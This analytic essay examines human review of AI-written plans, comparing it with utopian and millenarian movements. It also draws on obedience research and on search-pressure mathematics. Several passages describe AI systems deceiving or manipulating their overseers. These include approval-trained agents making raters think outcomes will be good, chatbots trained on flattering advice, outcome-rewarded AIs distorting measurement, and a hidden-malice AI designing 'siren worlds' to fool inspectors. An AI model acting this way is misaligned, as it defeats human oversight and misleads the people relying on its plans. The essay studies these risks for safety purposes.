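# What utopian and millenarian movements teach about human review of AI plans

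## What people do when they review an AI's plan

In human review of AI plans, a person, called the reviewer, approves, rejects or sends back a plan written by an AI system before anyone carries it out. A plan is a proposed course of action, with the steps, costs and results its author predicts. Review is routine in software work, where developers sign off an AI's plan for changing their code. Governments are moving the same way. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that US agencies that use AI to write regulations will find their decisions harder to explain and defend.

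The worry about such reviews has a long history, most of which doesn't involve computers. People in religious and political movements have sacrificed property, honesty or mercy for a promised future. It is not clear how much of this was due to the promise itself. An official reading an AI's proposal and a believer waiting for the end of the world both have to decide what to give up now for something they know only from a description, though it is not clear that they have much else in common.

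### Approval in training and in use

Human approval first plays a part during training, when developers show people the model's answers or proposed actions, collect ratings, and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. Developers now mix in other material, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the purest form of the idea, an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) concede in *MONA* that under their own approval-based training method, the AI still gains by making a human rater think an action will turn out well, which matters to anyone who later reads such a system's plans.

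People also approve plans when they use coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands over many steps. These agents now come with a "plan mode", which *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes. The agent reads the relevant files, traces how data moves through the program, and drafts a document listing what it intends to change and how. The developer can ask for revisions, and the agent writes code only after the developer accepts the plan. Accepting only gives the agent permission to proceed; it does not "certify the plan or predict the code". Felder and colleagues had agents carry out 32 accepted plans, and could check 51 requests that developers had got into those plans. Nine were missing or incomplete in the finished work.

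Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command, though rejecting a plan may be just a request for another draft. Of ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little or no review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Often they reasoned that they could undo the result or inspect it afterwards. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then checked the code line by line. Reviewing plans this lightly is sensible only when mistakes are easy to reverse.

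Better presentation helps reviewers to some extent. Felder and colleagues had sixteen developers review one plan in an ordinary plan mode and another in a tool that set out the plan's assumptions, decisions and tests separately. With the tool, developers spent an average of 18 minutes on review and revision instead of 8, asked for more tests and made more corrections to the software's intended behaviour. They were also more willing to let the agent go ahead (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale), but their scores on a three-question comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. The study is too small to settle much, but reviewers can evidently become more willing to approve a plan without any measurable gain in understanding.

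People are handing smaller approvals over to automated checks. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, swapped one routine permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the tool. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may do better. The automated check is now the default for most of the company's paying users. Financial pressure pushes in the same direction. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of an official who works on information technology at the US Agriculture Department. If this continues, people will make fewer and larger decisions, many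 of them about whole plans.

### The clinic plan

In this invented case, a country of 10 million people has 60 district hospitals. An AI proposes closing 40 of them within three years and replacing them with AI-run clinics, at a cost of $6 billion. It predicts 2,000 fewer deaths a year for 20 years, starting in year ten, or 40,000 in total. It also discloses that it expects 3,000 extra deaths during the transition. Its evidence comes from one pilot district.

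Nothing on the scale of the clinic plan is under way. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a real first step, a one-year programme in which an AI may examine patients and prescribe without direct human oversight, but only for mild-to-moderate acne. The clinic plan is far more extreme, but it resembles more modest reforms in that the harm comes early, the benefit comes late, and the case for the benefit is weak.

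If every figure is right, the plan saves 37,000 lives on balance. If the transition causes as many deaths as the AI predicts, the plan needs to save only 150 lives a year over the 20 years to break even on deaths, less than a tenth of what the AI promises. A reviewer who heavily doubts the promised benefit can therefore still talk themselves into signing because the promise is so large, even though nobody has checked it yet.

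### Judging before the event and after it

People can judge a plan either by how it turned out or by checking beforehand whether each step of its reasoning is sound. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research group working on AI tools for reasoning, gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of judging beforehand. Engineers had no record of very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts.

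Judging by results is usually better where possible, because it relies on what actually happened. For policy and for forecasts over decades, however, Ought describes gathering such results as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". In the clinic plan, the last of the 40 hospitals closes by year three and the first promised benefit arrives in year ten, so the country goes seven years without those hospitals and with no averted deaths to count. The full benefit is due only after about thirty years. A reviewer who insists on seeing results first will never approve a plan of this kind, so anyone who approves one has to rely on a forecast.

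*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly measured a weakness of forecasts. In the study, 200 people shopped for products whose features they could learn only by asking a chatbot. Some used a chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, before the outcome of the purchase was known. (Another language model stood in for human raters during training.) These shoppers rated the service 3.74 out of 5 on the spot. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. Others used a chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They rated it 3.69 before learning how their own purchase turned out and 3.71 after, with a regret rate of 23%.

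Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a rating given in advance measures what the user expects, and the advice itself helps to form that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore rewards advice that makes people hopeful. In their simulations, users' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice to them fell.

Despite this apparently strong argument for hindsight, Farquhar and colleagues argue for the opposite policy when training very capable systems. An AI rewarded for actual outcomes may learn a long strategy that distorts the measurement of those outcomes in a way no overseer can detect. They propose rewarding the AI based on the overseer's forecast and keeping the outcome out of the reward. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Farquhar and colleagues are guarding against schemes that unfold over many steps. They accept that their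 method does nothing about a single flattering answer, which is the fault the shopping study found.

A reviewer might get the benefit of hindsight early by simulating the outcome. Liang and colleagues found that the simulator need not be very accurate, provided its errors are independent of what the AI told the person. That condition is easy to meet when the outcome is whether a television has the promised resolution, but hard to meet for a health system over thirty years. Any simulation would rely on the same pilot district as the plan, and if the AI that wrote the plan also supplied the inputs, the simulation's errors would no longer be independent. Liang and colleagues expect complex, multi-stage processes to need a more adaptive approach.

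### Visions, utopian ideologies and millenarian movements

A vision is a description of a future offered as a reason to act, whether or not anyone knows how to reach it. One example is universal employment, the critic Fredric Jameson's preferred utopia. The Nation's *Utopia and Dystopia Are Twins* explains that Jameson saw such pictures as tools for finding out what is wrong with the present, not as blueprints. The clinic plan contains both a plan and something close to a vision. Officials know how to carry out the closures and the budget, but the 40,000 lives are a picture of the future based on one district.

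A utopian ideology holds that people can design and reach a far better society, usually by remaking the present one. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told the Soviet Communist Party's congress that scientific calculations showed the country would largely build communism within 20 years.

A millenarian movement is a group that expects a sudden and total transformation of the world, often by a stated date. For example, some Jehovah's Witnesses expected Armageddon in 1975. *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, quotes a stricter definition by the historian Norman Cohn. It requires a salvation for the faithful as a group that is on this earth, soon, sudden, and so complete that it brings perfection rather than a "mere improvement on the present". *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry by CenSAMM, a research centre that studies these movements,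 uses a looser definition that includes secular movements and "progressive" ones, in which people work to transform society themselves. Under this definition, some millenarian movements are hard to distinguish from utopian ideologies.

CenSAMM notes that liberals have used millenarian language to dismiss their rivals on the left and right as fanatics, and a reviewer could easily dismiss an ambitious hospital reform in the same way. The political scientist Lyman Tower Sargent argues in *In Defense of Utopia* that people need utopia even though it can be dangerous. In his account, the hope for a better life is central to human experience, and it becomes dangerous when ideology or religion distorts it or powerful people capture it for their own ends. Someone who calls the clinic plan utopian therefore still has to show where a reviewer would go wrong in approving it.

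### Three ways a reviewer can go wrong

One way reviewers can go wrong is by believing something false about what will happen, even if nobody has lied to them. A developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a component that couldn't be used on the company's network. Another team had recorded the restriction deep in its own wiki, but the plan was made without accounting for it. The clinic plan's reviewer would make this kind of error by assuming that the pilot district is typical when, for example, its patients were younger or its roads better.

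A reviewer can also get every fact right and still permit means they would normally forbid. Suppose an official believes that a health ministry must never knowingly let patients die to make a reform possible. The official reads that a plan will let 3,000 patients die, believes it, and signs because the plan promises to save 40,000. Signing is not an error for people who think that trade is right, but it is for this official, who still believes in the rule and set it aside because the promise was large.

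The remaining possibility is that the reviewer's values change. An official who used to care that dying patients have a nurse in the room may, after months of working with the plan's tables, care only about the number of deaths. If good reasons caused the change, the official has learned something. Value drift is a change in values that the person would have rejected beforehand and that no good reason supports.

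Sharma and colleagues made a similar division when they studied how AI assistants can weaken people's control over their own decisions. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince the person that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking economic need above the forest when they would not have done so themselves, or draft a public comment that does not express their view. The last case is broader than permitting forbidden means, since a person short of time can send a comment they disagree with without making an exception to any rule. In both, though, the action conflicts with values the person still has.

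The researchers then looked for these patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. The most common severe pattern, severe potential for distorting a person's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. We can infer little from this rate about officials reading policy proposals, because these were consumer chats, many of the worst about relationships and health, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what people did next. Another finding is more relevant to review. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average, so immediate approval is poor evidence that none of these errors has happened.

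Each error needs its own remedy. Better information about the pilot district would help a reviewer who has the facts wrong, but not the official who knows about the 3,000 deaths and signs anyway. Value drift is even harder to catch, because a reviewer whose values have drifted will look back at the decision and see nothing wrong with it.

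## What history shows about promised futures and abandoned values

In the worst cases of people abandoning their values for a promised future, the followers were usually also afraid, hungry, under attack or protecting their careers. A reviewer who treats the promise as the only cause will learn the wrong lesson from these cases.

### The Anabaptists in Münster

Anabaptists, Protestants who baptised adults on their own confession of faith, belonged to some forty independent sects across the German-speaking lands. Most were peaceful, but the authorities killed thousands of them. Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) traces the violence at Münster partly to a change of leader. The preacher Melchior Hoffmann had taught that Christ's thousand-year kingdom on earth would begin in 1533 and that believers should wait for it quietly. After Hoffmann was imprisoned in Strasbourg, Jan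 Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, took over as prophet. Matthys expected the same kingdom but told believers to prepare the way for it by taking up arms against the unrighteous.

The people of Münster, a town of about 10,000 in north-west Germany, had many grievances before any prophet arrived. A prince-bishop ruled the town, his clergy paid almost no tax, and monks competed with the town's craftsmen. Plague and crop failure struck in 1529, the price of rye almost trebled within a year, and an extra tax followed in 1530. The town's leading preacher, Bernhard Rothmann, moved from Lutheranism towards Anabaptism, and by October 1533 he was preaching that common property was the mark of a true Christian community. Sharing was still voluntary at this point. Some rich listeners cancelled debts owed to them, and some gave what they could spare to the poor.

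Matthys's emissaries reached Münster in January 1534 and baptised a reported 1,400 people within a week. In February the Anabaptists took up arms, occupied the town hall and won legal recognition. They announced that everywhere on earth except Münster would perish before Easter. Believers came from as far away as Frisia and Brabant while many Lutherans left, and on 23 February voters elected an overwhelmingly Anabaptist council.

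Matthys now wanted to execute the remaining Lutherans and Catholics. Bernhard Knipperdolling, a cloth merchant and one of the new burgomasters, pointed out that this would turn the whole outside world against the town. Instead, on 27 February, armed bands drove them out into a snowstorm without money or food. They included small children and women who had just given birth. Those who stayed had to accept baptism on pain of death. The bishop's siege began the next day.

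Cohn describes how the common ownership Rothmann had preached then became law. Matthys confiscated the exiles' belongings and had deacons hand them out to the poor. When a blacksmith spoke against him, Matthys killed the man in front of the assembled townspeople and jailed the citizens who called this illegal. The preachers told everyone to surrender their money, and some Anabaptists buried theirs. Matthys locked the most recently baptised residents in a church for hours, let them think they were about to die, and then announced that God had pardoned them. Even so, it took about two months to end private ownership of money.

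The world did not end at Easter. Matthys, sure of God's help, marched out against the besiegers with a handful of men and died. His successor was Jan Bockelson, a failed merchant of twenty-five better known as John of Leiden. Bockelson replaced the council with twelve elders and issued a code that prescribed death for adultery, lying, slander and quarrelling. He soon introduced polygamy, in a town where women of marriageable age outnumbered men by at least three to one. He argued with the preachers for days and finally threatened dissenters with the wrath of God.

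GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an entry in an online Mennonite encyclopedia, tells the rest of the story. Bockelson crushed a revolt and, after the defenders repelled an assault on 31 August, took the title of king. As supplies ran low, the defenders sent the old and the sick out of the town. In June 1535 a resident named Heinrich Gresbeck led the bishop's soldiers through a gate, and they killed most of the men.

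### Cohn's explanation and what historians dispute

Cohn's general explanation, as Baghos summarizes it in *Nuancing the ‘Millennium’ in the Writings of Norman Cohn*, is that anxious times make many people expect the end of the world, and charismatic leaders exploit this expectation by presenting themselves as saviours. Cohn had the twentieth century in mind. The British Academy's memoir *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) describes his book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* as an attempt to trace the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresy.

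Later historians have attacked both Cohn's evidence and his sociology. *Reframing the History of New Religious Movements* (Driedger and Wolfart, 2018) summarises Driedger's argument that Cohn relied on one highly polemical chronicle, by Hermann von Kerssenbrock. Driedger and Wolfart think Cohn thereby brought an old slander of religious outsiders into modern scholarship, as a theory that ties apocalyptic belief to violence. Kerssenbrock was a schoolboy in Münster when the movement started. Gresbeck, the only resident who lived through Anabaptist rule and wrote an account of it, had let the bishop's army in and had good reason to justify himself. *Sometimes It's the Place* (Suderman, 2017) also finds that interpretations of the Anabaptist kingdom have tended to be judgmental.

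Cohn believed that the movement drew above all on the propertyless and uprooted, and he kept that view in the third edition of his book. A few years later Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff published a study of Anabaptists who owned property in Münster, which found that their wealth was distributed much like that of the citizens who opposed them. James Stayer, who reports this result in GAMEO, adds that Rothmann had won over about half of the guild leaders, and that the well-to-do kept their privileges behind the appearance of common property. Kirchhoff's figures cover natives and not the thousands of immigrants, so Cohn may still be right about many of the latter. But poverty can't explain why one property owner joined and another with similar wealth did not.

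The scenes of crowds screaming and foaming at the mouth deserve the most suspicion, since the movement's enemies recorded them. The evidence for its policies is stronger. Rothmann himself boasted in a pamphlet of October 1534 that the community had abolished buying, selling and working for money, and in December he called for armed vengeance.

Hoffmann and Matthys promised their followers nearly the same future, but Hoffmann's followers waited for it while Matthys's fought for it. This suggests that what they were taught about how to reach that future mattered a great deal, though persecution had also hardened many of them in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doctrine. According to Stayer, Hoffmann's followers in the Netherlands began to doubt the prophets of Münster after the prophecy for Easter 1534 failed. The people inside the city knew it had failed too, but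 held out for another fourteen months. They had other reasons to do so: an army surrounded them, people were being executed inside the city, and the bishop's men were unlikely to forgive them if they surrendered.

The order of events in the town also supports this. The promise persuaded some rich people to give away money before anyone threatened them, but it took killings and staged reprieves to make everybody do it.

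### Counting the worst atrocities

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay from February 2026, counts mass killings since 1800 and argues that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst. It defines fanaticism by three features that reinforce one another: absolute certainty in a doctrine, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. One of the eight is the Taiping Rebellion, a holy war fought by followers of a self-proclaimed messiah, in which more than twenty million people died. The two exceptions among the ten are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

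They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. They then sorted the events with over 500,000 deaths each, which account for about 253 million deaths, by motive and type of government. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The remaining 15% apparently fell into neither category.

The authors admit that many of these numbers depend on judgement. They counted only intentional killing, which excluded the famines of British India and the roughly 30 million deaths of Mao's Great Leap Forward, but they included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s on the ground that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For three nineteenth-century events, they had to include deaths from hunger and disease because nobody had recorded them separately. They also split the Second World War into three entries.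 If they had ranked events by share of world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten and reduced the eight to seven.

None of this changes the general result. If we add the famines back, and count the Chinese one as fanatical and the Indian ones as not, the fanatical share falls only to about 66%.

The 69% is the share of deaths for which fanatical actors were responsible, which isn't necessarily the share that fanaticism caused. The authors name other important causes, including political and economic instability, competition for power, inequality, historical grievances and the personalities of leaders. They claim only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes of the eight atrocities. Their best evidence that it was a cause at all is that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all advocating violence with great certainty years before they held power,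 so the regimes they built can't have given them the idea.

One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, compares ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. On this view, the Mongols and the European colonisers killed because they were much stronger than their victims, and ideology was only sometimes present. A co-author replies that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism. The critic had already conceded this about the Great Purge, calling it useless and self-destructive. This partial agreement seems sensible. States have conquered weaker neighbours under nearly every creed, but it is hard to see what ordinary interest Stalin's government had in torturing loyal officials into confessing imaginary treason.

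The label "fanatical" is also rather loose. In comments on another copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology raises the massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments. The author who replies attributes the massacres largely to fanatical anti-communism and liberal democracies' failure to live up to their principles. Another reader notes that Marxists say much the same about Stalin. If analysts can call any sufficiently brutal policy fanatical once they see its results, fanaticism and brutality are linked partly by definition.

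The count is also of limited use to reviewers of plans because none of the three features is a promised future. The paper says that fanatics expect victory to bring utopia and that these stakes seem to justify any means, but it does not compare fanatical movements that promised a paradise with those that merely hated someone. The count gives good reason to fear certainty and hatred backed by a state, but much weaker reason to think that an attractive forecast would have a similar effect on an official with no enemy in mind.

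### Conformity, careers and belief

Followers may also do terrible things without believing very much, and the beliefs that are supposed to explain their behaviour may come only afterwards. The fanaticism essay suggests that some Nazi party members began with only moderate prejudice, found that extreme views helped their careers and that dissent was dangerous, and gradually came to believe what it was in their interest to say.

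The best-known argument over this concerns Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. Few of them were obvious choices for a killing squad. In July 1942 their commander told them to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów, about 1,500 people, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted the offer. By the end of its service the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

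Christopher Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from West German investigators' interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s. He estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot found some way out of it, and he knows of no case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians brought severe punishment, so fear of execution explains little. Browning puts more weight on the pressure to conform. A man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and seemed to reproach them. Career ambition also mattered. One lieutenant who refused to take part explained that he had a prosperous business at home and no interest in promotion.

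Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the policemen killed because German culture had taught them to hate Jews so deeply that they thought killing them was right. Reluctant men, he argued, would not have posed for cheerful photographs or been crueler than their orders required. He did not believe the policemen's excuses unless other evidence supported them.

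Browning recognised a problem with the testimony. A policeman who admitted to racial hatred would have given the prosecutors a motive for murder, so the men's silence about ideology in the interrogations proves little. But a historian who throws out everything they said in their own defence will inevitably make them look willing. Browning also pointed out that the battalion included a group of Luxembourgers, who had not grown up in German political culture and who, on the thin evidence available, seem to have behaved much like the rest. Hatred peculiar to Germans would not explain their behaviour. Browning better explains why so many different men took part, though Goldhagen was right that conformity alone does not account for the enthusiasm of some.

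Even if Goldhagen were right about everything, ordinary Germans would have killed Jews out of hatred rather than for a promised future. Lev Kopelev is a closer example of someone drawn by such a future. As a young Communist, he helped seize grain from starving Ukrainian peasants, and he later recalled believing that the cause required it.

Experiments can separate some of these causes. Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported on forty men who had answered an advertisement for a study of memory and learning. An experimenter told each man to punish a "learner" for wrong answers with electric shocks, adding 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a man hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of prompts. Twenty-six of the forty, or 65%, continued to 450 volts.

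Milgram then varied the situation. When the participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate, 30% obeyed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth did. When two other apparent participants refused to continue, full obedience dropped to 10%. Milgram explained obedience as a state in which people under authority see themselves as instruments of someone else's will.

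Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think this gets the psychology wrong. They argue that the participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the study's scientific purpose, an account they call engaged followership. With Joanne Smith, they tested the idea in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012). They described fifteen versions of the experiment to social psychologists and students, who judged how far each version would lead a participant to identify with the scientist or with the learner. Participants had obeyed more in the versions judged to encourage identification with the scientist than in those judged to encourage identification with the learner.

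The prompts provide more direct evidence. The last one ordered the participant to continue, telling him that he had no other choice. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, every participant who heard that order refused to go on. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney then used a milder task in *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014), asking people to pick insulting words for increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to the needs of the experiment kept people going better than orders did. If obedience were simply submission to command, the orders should have worked best.

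This is the best experimental support for the view that people will do harm for a cause they think worthwhile, but other evidence seriously challenges it. *Normalizing Trust* (2017), by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, examines 91 recordings of interviews that Milgram's staff held within minutes of the sessions. Obedient participants seldom said they had continued because the science was valuable. They much more often said they had assumed the learner was not really coming to harm. That is a factual error, and it calls for a different remedy than misplaced devotion. However, people do give convenient reasons for what they have just done, and participants may well have acted for both reasons, since a person who trusts an institution's aims will also find it easy to believe that it would not let anyone get hurt.

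### Utopias that ended quietly

All of these cases were chosen by starting from disasters. Historians write about Münster because of how it ended, and the fanaticism count includes only events with enormous death tolls. Cases chosen this way can show that many disasters involved fanatics or utopians, but not how often utopians cause disasters. If eight great atrocities came out of a thousand movements that promised a new world, more than 99% of the movements would have caused no such atrocity. Nobody knows how many movements there were, but we can look at groups that researchers selected for a different reason.

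Nineteenth-century America had many utopian communities. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty of them and classed as successful the nine that lasted at least 25 years. These tended to ask more of their members, such as handing over their property for good, giving up private family life or submitting to public criticism of their faults. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested part of this in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. Religious communes lasted longer if they required more sacrifices, such as celibacy or giving up alcohol, but such requirements made no detectable difference in secular communes.

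Both studies set out to explain how long communities survived, not to count violence, but the individual histories are mostly about debt, quarrels, fire and old age. Robert Owen's New Harmony in Indiana broke up in disputes after about two years. Brook Farm in Massachusetts lost its unfinished main building to a fire in 1846 and closed the following year. The Oneida community, whose members had practised a form of group marriage for decades, turned itself into a company that became famous for its cutlery. The Shakers, who were celibate, dwindled. Some of the period's religious movements were violent exceptions, and the worst case was probably the Mormon militia's killing of about 120 emigrants at Mountain Meadows in 1857. But people who joined American communes in the hope of a better world were far more likely to lose their savings than to kill anyone.

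Members of utopian and millenarian movements gave up a great deal for a promise, and many of them had thought about it carefully. A large sacrifice doesn't prove that the person making it is mistaken. The Xhosa who killed their own cattle in 1856–57 to fulfil a prophecy were certainly wrong about the facts, but a Shaker who gave up marriage may have got what he wanted.

The communes' peaceful record doesn't show that promises are harmless, though. The communes had no army and little power over outsiders, and a disappointed member could usually walk away, whereas Matthys controlled the gates of a town and Stalin controlled a state. The communes' record may reflect what they were able to do more than what their members would have agreed to. The clinic plan is closer to the state than to the commune, since the patients of the 40 hospitals never joined anything and most of them can't leave.

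### How far the comparison with reviewers holds

The people of Münster lived for sixteen months among fellow believers, with soldiers outside the walls and their lives at stake, while a reviewer may spend an hour with a document. Fear, hunger and isolation explain much of what happened in Münster, and they are absent from an ordinary review. We therefore cannot use these movements to estimate how often officials who read plans will err. An hour also seems very short for a reviewer's values to drift, although a civil servant who spends two years in a reform programme, among colleagues who all believe in it, is closer to the believers' situation.

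Milgram's participants are a much better match. They were strangers to the experimenter, nobody threatened them, and the session took about an hour. Most of them still went along with something that appeared to be hurting a man, for the sake of a respectable purpose. So keeping a review short offers little protection. Obedience did fall steeply when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, and a written plan may influence its reader even less. But obedience rose with distance from the victim, and the reviewer of the clinic plan never meets any of the 3,000 patients who, by the plan's estimate, would die in the transition. Nobody has run Milgram's variations with an AI's plan in place of the experimenter, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

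Any ministry has counterparts to the battalion's lieutenant with the business at home. An official whose promotion depends on a reform may approve it without finding its vision at all attractive, and more sober language in the plan would not change that. In Milgram's laboratory, most participants refused to continue after two others refused aloud. Reviewers are probably also freer to say no when they can see that a colleague has done so.

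Knipperdolling argued against massacring the unbelievers on the grounds that it would have bad consequences for the town. He won, and the town drove them into the snow instead. This kind of objection holds only while the consequences look bad. A reviewer today who opposes the 3,000 deaths only because they might provoke a public outcry has no answer to a revised plan that includes a good communications strategy.

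The siege most closely resembles the period after a reviewer has approved a plan. Believers in the Netherlands could drop the prophecy when Easter passed because they had comparatively little to lose by doubting it. Those inside the walls had already expelled their neighbours and could not go back. A reviewer who has not yet approved the plan is in a position like that of the Dutch believers. Once the ministry has closed thirty hospitals and dismissed their staff, the people in charge will have strong reasons to go on believing in the benefits due in year ten, whatever the early figures show.

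## Limiting how hard an AI searches for a plan reviewers will like

A reviewer normally reads one plan, but the AI may have written and discarded many others first. Search pressure is how many candidates a plan was selected from and how strongly the selection favoured plans that score well with the judges. It matters because a reviewer who judges most plans correctly can still be wrong about nearly all the plans they see, if the selection favoured plans they overrate.

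### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but tightly restricted. It may only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, the steps work perfectly. The restrictions force the AI to be honest throughout, so it can cause harm only through which world it chooses to show.

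Armstrong argues that this AI would design a siren world, a future built to look irresistible while hiding something terrible. It would probably succeed, because the inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a universe. Those criteria include the inspectors' values, the questions they would ask, the statistics they would request and any trick they might use to uncover the truth. A superintelligence could satisfy them all and still leave plenty of room for suffering. Armstrong describes a world that might deceive him. It would look wrong and frightening at first but hint at something deeper, and the longer he studied it, the better he would seem to understand his own values.

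If a siren world is possible, a search through every possible world for the most appealing one could return it, even without an evil designer.

One objection is that good worlds may be much more common than siren worlds, because it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness while miserable, and a siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to conceal it. Someone who picked at random among the top-rated worlds might therefore usually get a good one. Armstrong doesn't dispute this, but he replies that siren worlds are not the only danger. A marketing world is a future selected for seeming good to inspectors, and it need not involve any hidden malice. However rare such worlds are, a search for the highest score will find them, because everything in them is arranged to raise the score. He compares a ruler whose happy people do as they like with one whose people are puppets that can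 appear to feel anything. If an outsider scores both populations on signs of happiness, the puppets will score higher, because happy people don't spend all their time showing that they are happy.

Adding checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the inspectors first read a summary of each world, then run automated tests, then look briefly at the worlds that remain. The search will return a world that has an excellent summary, passes the tests and appeals to the inspectors, but it may be no better in any other respect.

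A commenter found a gap in Armstrong's argument. The most appealing world is unlikely to be the best one, but that doesn't make it worse than average. If appeal and quality were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the most appealing one would on average be as good as an acceptable world picked at random. For it to be terrible, increasing appeal has to lower quality. That can easily happen when both depend on the same budget. The clinic plan could score higher by moving money from rural ambulances, which its reviewers don't ask about, to shorter waiting times, which they do ask about. But this tradeoff is a further assumption that holds for only some plans.

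### How much of a high score is real

Suppose a reviewer's score for a plan is its true value plus an error, and that across all drafts the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Because value and error vary equally, half of any high score is, on average, error. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts has an expected score of about 2.18 and an expected true value of about 1.09. The expected true value rises to 2.29 with 1,000 drafts and 3.44 with 1,000,000. In each case, the amount by which the reviewer overrates the winning draft is, on average, equal to its expected true value.

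In this model a harder search always finds better plans, though with sharply diminishing returns. The reviewer only has to discount the score, by an amount that depends on the reviewer's accuracy. The real share of the excess is the variance of true value divided by the variance of the score. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of true value, its variance is nine times as large, and only a tenth of the excess is real. The best of 1,000 drafts then has an expected true value of 1.03, slightly less than the more accurate reviewer got from 10. Armstrong is right that checks cannot make an unlimited search safe, but in a limited search a more accurate check can improve the chosen plan more than generating a hundred times as many drafts.

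Human ratings contain a lot of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings of the kind developers use to train AI. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency also pushed ratings in a particular direction, so recruiting more raters of the same kind would not remove the bias.

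Now suppose the AI wrote 1,000 drafts for the health ministry and submitted the clinic plan because it had the highest forecast, 40,000 deaths averted, while the average draft would avert none. If the AI's forecast errors vary about as much as the drafts' true effects, the best estimate for the clinic plan is 20,000. If the errors are three times as wide, it is 4,000. That is 200 lives a year, only 50 more than the number needed to make up for the 3,000 deaths in the transition. The 3,000 is probably too low as well, because a search for attractive plans also favours drafts that understate their harms. To work out the discount, the ministry needs to know how good the average draft is. It can't learn that from the winning draft, but a random sample of the discarded ones would help.

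These calculations assume that very large errors are extremely rare. When error is heavy-tailed, they are less rare, and a very high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from exceptional quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the plans that pass approaches that of a plan picked at random as the score required to pass keeps rising. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, expected true value instead keeps rising, without limit if true value is unbounded.

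Kwa and colleagues then tested two public reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers doubt that errors in practice are independent of quality. A program's scores for short chatbot texts are also weak evidence about how badly an official could overrate a health reform.

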